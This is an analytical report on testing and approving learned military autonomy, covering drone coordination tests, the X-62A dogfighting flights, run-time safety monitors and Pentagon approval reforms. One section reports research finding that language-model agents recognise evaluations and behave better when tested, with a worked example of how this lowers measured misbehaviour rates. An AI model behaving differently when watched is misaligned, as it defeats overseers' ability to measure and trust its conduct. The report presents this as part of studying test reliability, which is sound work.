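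The usual test for this fault is "cross-play". Researchers train agents several times by the same method and pair agents from different runs. Five runs give ten mixed pairs, and the cross-play score is the average result of those pairs. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a stricter version pairs agents trained by different methods. This is closer to the case of two contractors supplying drones for the same battalion. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, recommends testing with partners the agent has never encountered, including some trained with different goals.

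Developers often try to prevent the problem by training each agent with a wide variety of partners. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that this often fails to produce agents that work reliably with partners they did not train with. Their method blocks some situations during training, which exposes the agent to many kinds of poor partner. It did better on several benchmarks and with human partners.

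In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the training task but kept a single partner. Agents trained on one task could not handle new ones, even very similar ones. Agents trained on many tasks worked better with real people than agents trained by competing methods did. This suggests that if an army trains drones together for a month on one range, they might cooperate well only on that range.

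These are simulated tasks, often with only two agents, so they provide little evidence about large networks with poor radio links. But a small test can mislead, because the chance of losing at least one report rises with the number of drones. Suppose drones have learned to divide a search area using the latest position reports, each drone needs a report from every other, and the radio loses 5 per cent of reports at random. Two drones exchange two reports in each round, and both arrive 90 per cent of the time, compared with only 6 per cent for all 56 reports exchanged by eight drones.

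In a two-drone trial, the drones would therefore have full information nine times out of ten, but with all eight flying, some information would nearly always be missing. The drones might cope well, but if they had trained only on complete reports, engineers could not be sure without flying all eight over a bad link. The Army's small network tests for Future Combat Systems did not answer a similar question.

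### Behaviour that changes under test

All of these tests depend on a system behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. For language-model agents, that has become doubtful. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of "evaluation awareness", in which a model recognises in its written reasoning that it is probably being tested, rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that this recognition made models behave better.

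This could distort a score. Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8 per cent if it recognises 2 per cent of tests, and 7.9 per cent if it recognises 20.6 per cent. The measured rate is almost a fifth lower in the second case, but the model behaves the same in use. The real effect could be larger than estimates based on written reasoning, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

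This result concerns language-model agents. Nobody has shown the same effect in flight or targeting controllers, and there is no obvious reason why a controller that only turns sensor readings into stick movements would treat a test differently. It might behave differently on a range because the range looks different, but that is ordinary distribution shift. The concern would be more relevant if an army used a language model to plan missions or summarise reports in a command post. Testers could then compare the model's test results with logs from real operations, which it would be less likely to mistake for a test.

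### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The best-known military flights with learned software took place under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. ACE used the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified to imitate other aircraft and carry experimental control software. The programme went from simulated dogfights to real flight in less than three years, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

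The first campaign, in December 2022, had 12 flight tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that ACE's agents dogfought against simulated opponents, while agents from one of AFRL's own programmes fought simulated opponents beyond visual range. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then tried attacks and finally nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

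A review board that saw only the agents' simulated victories would have missed two problems that emerged before and during live flight. The agents had learned to fight in "billions" of simulated runs and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so engineers had to add them before the flights, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports. During the flights, pilots noticed that one agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target, and engineers added that limit to the training. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the developer's own account, claims an immediate improvement in the next tests.

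Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Some changes took less than a day. Engineers could load an agent from a laptop beside the jet, or sometimes after take-off, and switch between agents in minutes.

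New agents had to fly safely in simulation before they flew in the aircraft, but the team had no formal proof that each new version was safe. It relied on a protective system that Air Force engineers had proven in the late 1990s and left unchanged during the upgrade. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", but said that no test flight carried more risk than normal F-16 flying. An official from the laboratory's programme said the safety trips were the reason teams could update an agent and fly it again within hours.

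The safety pilots never had to use their own switch during the dogfights. James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, also said that the agents had not broken the training rules, such as those on safe distances (The Debrief). That is encouraging, but it does not show how often the automatic safety trips intervened. The software also kept changing between the 21 flights, so they provide less evidence about any one agent than 21 flights with the same software would.

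Officials also did not publish who won. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told reporters that its purpose was to establish a way of testing such agents safely in air combat (Defense One, 2024). After a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed combat, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but outsiders can't judge that claim without the scores or the rules of the fights. The public evidence supports the narrower claim that a learned agent can fly a fighter in close combat safely enough to test, with a pilot and a protective system aboard. According to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), Valpiani acknowledged that there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

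The early flights also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not yet use real sensors or face jamming or uncooperative opponents. The Air Force began testing with real sensors in April 2026, when an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Even if all 27 succeeded, that would rule out only failure rates above about 11 per cent, and only for similar targets in similar conditions.

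In a parallel experiment, engineers installed another company's agent and tested rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits that its operators set (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). By July 2026, an AI agent was also flying a modified standard F-16, whose pilot could take back control with a switch. DARPA (2026) plans to test several agents together on a group of these aircraft, which should provide some of the missing evidence on how learned agents interact. Valpiani, by then a general, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

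### How a run-time monitor works

The X-62A's safety trips are a kind of run-time monitor, a simple program that watches a complicated one and overrides it when necessary. In the standard design, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes, engineers don't have to prove that the learned controller is safe. They have to verify the monitor, the switch and a backup controller, which are all much simpler. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) sets out the switching rule, which works like this:

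1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. The monitor checks whether that position, speed and attitude are in the "safe set". These are the states from which the backup controller can still keep the aircraft within its limits.
4. If they are, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the aircraft gets the backup controller's command instead.
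5. The monitor repeats the check for the next command.

Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross, and it needs 60 metres to turn round. A monitor checks its position once a second. If the drone is 90 metres from the boundary, another second of flight would leave it with 70 metres, so the monitor allows the learned controller's command to fly straight on. At 75 metres, another second would leave only 55, so the backup controller has to turn the drone now. The monitor doesn't need an explanation of the learned controller's command in either case.

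The Air Force already uses this idea to protect human pilots. When its automatic ground-collision system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. The design also helps with learned software, because retraining the controller doesn't change the monitor or the backup, and engineers can keep much of their evidence for those parts. The whole system still needs a retest, as the Pentagon's directive requires, but the monitor and backup may already keep the most dangerous flying errors under control.

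A sudden switch can disrupt a demanding manoeuvre, so some newer monitors blend the two sets of commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, gave the backup controller a share of control equal to

λ = e^(−βh)

where h is roughly the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and β sets how early the monitor steps in. When the margin is zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. If the engineers choose β so that the backup has half of the control at a margin of five seconds, it has a quarter at ten seconds and very little at 30.

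Flight tests of the monitor on the X-62A in September 2024 used a level turn through 180 degrees as the backup manoeuvre. In five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and position. The monitor completed all 14 test points and kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace. Acceleration exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup.

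The overshoots happened because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the monitor's model assumed. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind, and the mathematical guarantee holds only to the extent that the model is accurate. The tests did not include a learned pilot, which might issue combinations of commands that a human wouldn't think of. Singletary runs a company that develops such monitors, so an independent test would be valuable. Still, the tests were tougher because the pilots were trying to break the limit rather than respect it.

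A run-time monitor's main weakness is that it can check only what it can measure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most monitors focus on vehicle safety, such as avoiding collisions. It proposes one that also checks whether a command would take the vehicle into a restricted area or leave it unable to finish its task. For an armed drone, such a check could prevent attacks near a hospital marked on the map.

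The monitor would not protect an ambulance on an ordinary road if the detector labelled it as a truck, because the attack would not break any limit on speed, height or position. A second detector with a different sensor might help, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If the enemy feeds the drone a false position, the monitor may keep that false position inside the boundary while the drone itself is outside it.

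Some detector failures have a simple warning sign. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring light levels from the aircraft so that the crew knows when the detector is no longer useful. This is cheap and would deal with the worst result in their experiment, but no similar instrument exists to warn the crew of a new kind of camouflage.

The table below compares ways of finding these faults. The ratings are rough judgements based on the experiments, not measured detection rates. "Chosen conditions" means that testers deliberately include listed conditions and report the results for each separately. "New opponent" means an opponent that trains against the finished version. "Full network" means all the drones, with unfamiliar partners and poor links.

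| Fault | Familiar test data | Ordinary field missions | Chosen conditions | New opponent | Full network | Run-time monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor light or weather that testers listed | Rarely caught | Sometimes caught | Caught | Sometimes caught | Rarely caught | Sometimes caught |
| A condition that nobody listed | Rarely caught | Rarely caught | Rarely caught | Sometimes caught | Rarely caught | Rarely caught |
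| A weakness that an enemy can learn to exploit | Rarely caught | Rarely caught | Rarely caught | Sometimes caught | Rarely caught | Rarely caught |
| Clashing conventions between partners | Rarely caught | Rarely caught | Rarely caught | Rarely caught | Caught | Rarely caught |
| Poor coordination when messages are lost | Rarely caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Caught | Rarely caught |
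| Better behaviour under test (language-model agents) | Rarely caught | Rarely caught | Rarely caught | Rarely caught | Rarely caught | Sometimes caught |
| Flight outside set limits | Rarely caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Caught |
| Wrong target inside all limits | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Rarely caught |

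## Faster and conditional approval since 2025

Tests with trained opponents, unfamiliar partners and full networks need staff to plan and run them. Since May 2025 the Pentagon has cut its independent test office while asking for far more money for drones. According to Inside Government Contracts, the fiscal 2027 budget request included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told officials to approve counter-drone equipment sooner, reuse one another's approvals and temporarily accept unfinished paperwork.

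### Fewer testers

In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), an order dated 27 May, Hegseth limited DOT&E to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. He gave officials seven days to send dismissal notices and end contractors' support, and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Published figures for the cut range from about half to three-quarters because they start from different counts.

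| What was counted | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts that were filled | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian and military staff, by a defence official's count | 94 | 45 | 52% |

The first two rows use GAO figures reported by Breaking Defense. The third uses a count from Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), which included only 82 civilians. That count may leave out civilians on loan from the armed services, whom Hegseth sent back to their own departments. His order allowed the office 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Military Times reported in July 2026 that the office had partly recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, but that is the same total the order allowed, so there may have been no recovery.

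DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, after ranging between 237 and 266 since fiscal 2021. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose, from about two to nearly six.

In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), draws most of its figures from GAO's slides. It reports that staff went about two months without access to test data held by the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose support contract the Pentagon had stopped. The office also lost its senior deputies, whose rank had put them on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programmes. Those leaders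 can more easily ignore faults found by junior analysts.

Programmes on the fast acquisition routes get the least independent oversight. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programmes, but by February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require this oversight.

The defence act for fiscal 2026 already requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its statutory work. According to the letter, by May 2026 the Pentagon had produced neither a justification for the cuts nor the analysis of their effects that Congress had ordered. In June DOT&E was still studying its workload.

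None of this proves that a faulty weapon has reached troops because of the cuts. Military Times pointed out in July 2026 that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm a case. Such a case would be hard to find because the people who would have recorded the fault have left.

By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports from public view, and reading them now requires a Pentagon access card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) quotes an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is a reasonable concern about future reports but a weaker reason to withdraw old ones, which adversaries have had years to copy. The law also requires DOT&E to send Congress a version that can be released without restriction whenever the main report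 is secret.

### More power for the people who buy

In November 2025 Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of weapons buying. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. He was willing to accept a greater risk of buying something that turns out badly so that troops would not go without equipment. He replaced programme executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who are each responsible for a group of related programmes and may trade performance against cost and time.

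Bill Guyan, an executive at the defence supplier Leonardo DRS, approves of the change. He told McHale (2026), in *Positive feedback for DoD's PAE initiative*, that testers, buyers and requirements staff each used to be able to "stop the train". Now, he said, the portfolio acquisition executive (PAE) can listen to them all and then decide that "this is good enough, we'll fix the rest of it later".

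Guyan sells to the Pentagon, so he has reasons to like faster decisions. He may also exaggerate the change, since officials could already approve production over testers' objections, as Ashton Carter did with Increment 1 in 2009. But a portfolio executive could help with integration. If one person is responsible for the drone, the radio and the command software, that person is also responsible for faults between them. Whether the executive looks for those faults depends on whether "good enough" means accepting only flaws like a heavy battery, or also approving the drones before anyone has flown all eight together.

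For drones, Hegseth went further in June 2026. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It gives one official, who reports to the Deputy Secretary, authority over small drones, most drone boats, ground robots, swarming software and counter-drone systems. Existing major acquisition programmes stay outside. The manager may:

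- approve programmes at their milestones;
- decide when a system is ready for mass production;
- oversee operational tests;
- write the safety certification standards;
- halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

The manager also sets common technical standards for data and interfaces. This is an improvement for drone networks, because the eight drones, their radio and the command post would have to follow the same standards, and one office could order a test of them together.

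The drawback is that the manager who has to deliver drones quickly also judges whether they are ready. The same manager leads the Pentagon's dealings with Congress on these programmes and will help decide which information about them is secret. People seldom look hard for faults in their own work, which is a good reason to keep operational testers independent of developers. Major programmes must wait for an operational test before production, but they are mostly outside this portfolio. For other programmes, an independent assessment depends largely on whether DOT&E chooses to oversee them.

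The manager must report test outcomes to the Deputy Secretary every quarter, and had to plan "criteria and milestones for production gates" within 120 days of appointment. The gates could be quite strict if the criteria include testing a full network under jamming and are fixed before the results arrive, but they will add little if the manager can relax the criteria whenever production falls behind.

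### The counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on approving counter-drone equipment, such as jammers, interceptors and the sensors that direct them. Unauthorized drones had been flying over American bases while commanders waited for safety reviews, radio frequencies and permission to connect equipment to military networks. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which Hegseth set up in 2025 to lead counter-drone work, coordinates the new approval process.

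The table combines the Department's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, with a summary by ExecutiveGov.

| Situation | What the memo requires |
|---|---|
| A decision takes time | Commanders weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment |
| Another service or federal agency has cleared the equipment | Approvers use its documents to speed up their own decision |
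| Testing suggests low or manageable risk, but paperwork is unfinished | Approvers give interim, conditional or time-limited approval |
| An approver refuses | The approver signs a written explanation and sends it to the task force |
| An approver has not answered after 30 days | The applicant tells the Secretary's office |
| A service has already reviewed the weapon's safety | It does not repeat the review unless a "material change" creates a new risk |
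| A weapon needs legal review | Lawyers generally finish within 10 days of getting the information they need |

Delay is rightly counted as a risk, since a base without a working jammer is exposed to drone attacks, but it is hard to compare with the risk of fielding a faulty jammer. Suppose a base expects a damaging drone attack once every 200 weeks, and a new jammer would stop half of them. Ten more weeks of testing would then let through 0.025 more attacks on average. Suppose also that the tests have a one in ten chance of finding a fault that, if missed, would have an even chance of causing an equally serious accident. Skipping the tests would then cause 0.05 accidents on average, so the base should wait. If attacks came every 20 weeks, waiting would let through 0.25 more attacks, and the base should switch the jammer on.

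So an approver needs an estimate of the threat, the likely faults and the harm each could do. The memo makes the harm from waiting much easier to see than the harm from a bad approval. An approver who refuses must send a signed explanation to a task force whose purpose is to get equipment into use. The Department's announcement lists no duty to explain an approval or to report one that went wrong, so an official who is unsure will probably find it safer to approve.

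Written refusals can also help the task force spot recurring problems. If three bases reject the same jammer because it disturbs aircraft navigation, the task force can see the pattern, which it would miss if the bases just didn't answer. Under the memo, a request left unanswered for 30 days goes to the Secretary's office for a decision rather than being approved automatically.

*Reusing approvals.* Repeating a review of the same data wastes time and adds almost no information, but repeating a test produces new data. If three services each ran 60 test missions under similar conditions without a failure, the combined 180 missions would rule out failure rates above about 1.7 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for one service alone. Approvers could easily confuse the two and cancel useful tests along with redundant reviews.

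The task force could prevent this by pooling the results. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants it to store technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. The task force adopted standard testing guidelines in March 2026, which should make results from different ranges easier to combine.

Shared test results still need a description of the test site. A jammer that worked safely at a remote desert base might interfere with a civilian airport beside another base, even if its settings and purpose are the same. The memo should count the surroundings as part of the "use case", or reviewers could miss the most important difference between two sites.

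*Interim approval.* Suppose an interceptor has brought down 20 test drones without damaging anything else. At 95 per cent confidence, its accident rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent per shot. A commander might accept that risk over an empty range but not next to a runway, so the approval has to specify both the weapon and where soldiers may fire it.

If a service misses a deadline for repairs, the equipment usually stays in use unless somebody acts. A time limit on the approval has an advantage over such a condition because somebody has to renew the approval to keep the equipment in use. That advantage disappears if officials renew without new evidence. They would presumably have to explain a refusal in writing, which would push them towards renewal.

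Hegseth's corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, mainly changed who handles legal work, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel for the new portfolio managers. The new copy also dropped a line under which that deputy would have helped to coordinate "a fielding review". The published account does not suggest that Hegseth tightened or loosened the test for approval. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", which implies that approval was the right decision.

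### Is a retrained classifier a material change?

Suppose a gun protects an air base from drones, using a learned classifier to tell hostile drones from everything else in the sky. Attackers switch to a drone with an unfamiliar shape, so engineers retrain the classifier on pictures of it. Does the system need another safety review if the gun, its mounting and its mission stay the same?

The Department's announcement rules out a second review if the weapon, its configuration and its purpose have stayed the same, unless a "material change" makes it riskier. Retraining the gun's model changes the configuration if the model version is part of it, and the service may then review the gun again. If officials instead treat the model as data, like an updated map, the configuration stays the same, and a second review depends on whether the retraining created a new risk, which nobody can know before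 testing the new version.

An updated classifier can have the same average error rate as the old one but make more errors on one type of aircraft. Suppose engineers test both on recordings of 1,000 friendly aircraft, and each wrongly classifies four as hostile. The old classifier's errors are all light aircraft. If the new one's are all medical helicopters, and the recordings contain only 20 of those, the error rate for medical helicopters has risen from zero to 20 per cent. A safety reviewer would surely want to know that before the gun went back into use.

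Every retraining should require a test, though not always a full review. Engineers could run the new classifier on recorded flights overnight. If it made no mistakes on about 3,000 independent recordings of friendly aircraft, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate for similar aircraft was below one in 1,000. Any new mistake involving a protected kind of aircraft would trigger a safety review and live trials. This rule would rarely delay a good update by more than a day or two.

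Recordings contain only what has already flown past, so a new kind of friendly aircraft still needs its own test. If engineers keep adjusting the classifier until it passes the same 3,000 recordings, those recordings gradually become training data, and passing becomes weaker evidence that the classifier will work on new ones. An independent team should keep some recordings secret and add new ones.

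Reviewers also need to compare each version with the last one that passed a full review. If they compare each version only with the one before it and allow the drone detection rate to fall by one percentage point each time, ten updates could lower the rate from 90 to 80 per cent without any update breaking the rule. Directive 3000.09's rule on when a changed weapon needs a new senior review has the same weakness. If the Pentagon adopted the proposal in CSIS's analysis to count targeting software as a weapon in its own right, a new classifier would be a change to the weapon itself, which would be much harder to call immaterial.

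Any of these comparisons requires a record of which version is which. A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that this record goes into the software's evidence package, alongside something like a software bill of materials, which is a list of the software's components. A person must also review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and MeriTalk notes that automated tests written by AI get the same scrutiny as other code.

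The wording is aimed at AI that helps programmers write or check code. It does not clearly cover a classifier that is itself the product, although officials say they want to trace "AI-driven components". The instruction separately requires each part of the department to check an AI system's performance before deployment and to keep checking it in use. If the Pentagon also applied the record to classifiers, an official could check the configuration simply by comparing the version number on the gun with the one on the approval.

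### Project Agincourt and the new command

On 30 September 2026, two days after signing the counter-drone memo, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to prepare a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring together the services' scattered drone work. Owen West, who took leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, runs the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Under a memo of 30 November, they must propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and bring the command to an initial capability by 1 October 2027.

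The Army's timetable is similar. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered faster fielding by fiscal 2028, which starts on the day the new command is due. According to the National Law Review, his list covers autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats, obstacle-breaching systems, reconnaissance and teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Future Combat Systems had many of the same elements, and the Army worked on it for six years without finding out whether the network would work. Sensors, radios and software are much better now, but the Army has only about a year to get operational test results if it wants them before it starts to field these systems.

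In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, West and Strasiser promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut". They also said that nobody would declare the new systems "ready on paper". They did not say in the letter when operational testing will begin.

This is a better standard than a count of delivered drones, which was the Pentagon's goal for Replicator. But the winning score in a competition tends to overstate how reliably the winner will perform in the field. Suppose ten firms enter drones that all hit the target 70 per cent of the time, and each drone makes 20 attempts. The best score will average about 17 hits, or 85 per cent, purely by luck. Officials can avoid this error by testing the winner again and judging it on the new results alone.

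Combat performance is the most realistic evidence, but it comes too late to inform the decision to field a system. The Pentagon can use it to decide whether to buy more of what soldiers are already using.

The portfolio manager's office currently handles developmental testing, and a joint task force for autonomous warfare handles operational testing, according to the National Law Review. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act would create a command similar to the task force, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget and operational test authority. In October 2026 only the Senate version contained this section, and it was unclear whether the final act would include it.

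The command would then test weapons that it had helped to buy and that its own forces would use. Those forces would have good reason to want reliable drones, but the buying deadline would give their commanders good reason to accept weak ones. The same Senate draft would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against an adaptive enemy. The two provisions could be compatible if the command ran the tests and DOT&E approved the plans and reported separately to Congress, much as it already does with the services' test agencies. DOT&E would have to be larger than it is now to do this.

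The project can go ahead without new legislation. The President can create a combatant command and then notify Congress, but the commander would need Senate confirmation, and broad powers over budgets and buying may need a new law. According to the November memo, which Vincent obtained, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if there is no legislation. The Pentagon would then decide for itself how independent the testers should be.

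### Results from the water and the range

Few results from current programmes are public, and the clearest ones concern integration. Reuters reported in August 2025 that two of the Navy's drone boats, one made by Saronic and the other by BlackSea, had collided in a test off California the previous month. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, the other hit it and ran over its deck. In an earlier test, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A source blamed human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another firm.

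The programme found these faults during testing, as it was supposed to. They resemble the timing and interface faults of the imaginary drone network, since each boat might have done well alone. They also suggest an inexpensive test for any fleet that mixes suppliers, which is to stop one boat without warning and see what the others do.

Replicator, the plan to field thousands of inexpensive drones by August 2025, also had trouble with coordination. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the program had fallen well short of its target. According to the newspaper, some drones were unreliable, others were too expensive or too slow to make, and the Pentagon had struggled to find software that could control many drones from different makers together. If so, waiving a few reviews would not have been enough to meet the target, because the drones could not work as a network without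 that software.

In June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit held a four-day trial in Alaska to see whether long-range attack drones could find, follow and hit targets while jammers disrupted their navigation and communications (Military Times, *Jammed and confused*, 2025). Two American makers took part. Two Ukrainian firms on the same project, each paired with an American software company, stayed in Ukraine, where their drones were flying in the war. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of the unit's autonomy projects, told reporters that the United States was "really far behind".

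The trial gave the Pentagon an early look at how drones performed under jamming. FCS's first spin-outs had reached their production decision without a comparable early look. But four days with a handful of drones can reveal only common faults. The Ukrainian makers were collecting far more experience from drones used against an enemy trying to defeat them.

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fight alongside crewed jets, first flew in August 2025. Colonel John Cummings of Air Combat Command told Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* that the drones' autonomy and control architecture could benefit other programmes, such as surveillance drones, tankers and transport aircraft.

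Reuse of this kind raises the same problem as the reuse of approvals. Suppose five types of aircraft each complete 100 flights without a failure. If the software behaves the same way in all of them, the 500 flights together rule out failure rates above about 0.6 per cent. If its behaviour depends on how each aircraft turns and what its sensors detect, each type has only its own 100 flights, which rule out rates above about 3 per cent. A fault in the shared software could still affect all five types at the same time.

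### The case for speed, and what it depends on

The best argument for faster approval is that delay can make test results worthless. If an enemy changes its jamming every month, a drone that takes a year to pass its tests has been tested against outdated jamming. Hegseth wrote in his June memo that America's adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year. Critics of his methods also accept that the old process was too slow. In its annual assessment of weapon programmes, quoted by Defense Daily, GAO called the department "alarmingly slow" to deliver new capabilities.

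GAO wants testers to be involved earlier, run repeated small tests and get regular feedback from users. These changes might make testing quicker. GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies for software and urgent needs included some of these practices, but that the policies for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most of the spending, largely did not. GAO made 13 recommendations on this in December 2025. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Pentagon cut its testers quickly, but according to Warren and Norcross, it had not carried out any of the recommendations by August 2026.

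An army can also learn things from early use that it cannot learn from a test. A unit that flies 20 missions a day completes 600 in a month, ten times the 60 flown in the test, and it meets real weather and a real enemy. A fault that occurs once in 500 missions would probably go unnoticed in the test but has about a 70 per cent chance of appearing in that month.

The army learns from the fault only if someone reports it. If units fly 1,000 missions and the fault occurs on one in 500, it has an 86 per cent chance of appearing at least once. If soldiers report only one failure in five, the chance that engineers hear of it drops to 33 per cent. Failures that resemble bad luck will go unreported most often. When a drone misses a camouflaged truck, the operator sees nothing on the screen and has nothing to report. Conditional fielding is therefore better at finding crashes and frozen screens than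 missed or mistaken targets, unless units save their recordings and someone later checks them against what was there.

The limits on use also have to hold in the field. An interim approval might forbid soldiers to use a jammer within ten kilometres of an airport, but tired soldiers may forget the rule, and a commander whose base is under attack may decide that it does not fit the emergency. A run-time monitor can enforce a limit on distance, height or area, but not one such as "use only against hostile drones", which depends on the classifier identifying those drones correctly.

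Someone must also be able to withdraw an approval quickly. Suppose 100 sites each use the same counter-drone system twice a day, and one use in 500 causes a dangerous error. That makes two errors every five days. If officials take a month to withdraw approval after recognising the fault, about 12 more errors will happen. If they take two days, there will probably be at most one.

The portfolio manager has the authority to halt fielding, but using it will be difficult. Withdrawing a counter-drone system leaves the base exposed, and under the September memo officials have to treat that exposure as a risk. The manager would also be stopping a product that the same office had declared ready. An independent tester could recommend withdrawal with much less to lose, and a commander would agree more readily if the task force kept a replacement or the previous software version ready to install.

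Time limits would work best if each approval listed the conditions that would end it, such as two unexplained attacks on friendly aircraft, or a month without failure reports from a unit that uses the system daily. A month without reports more likely means that the unit isn't recording failures than that none occurred, because no complex system runs that long without any trouble.
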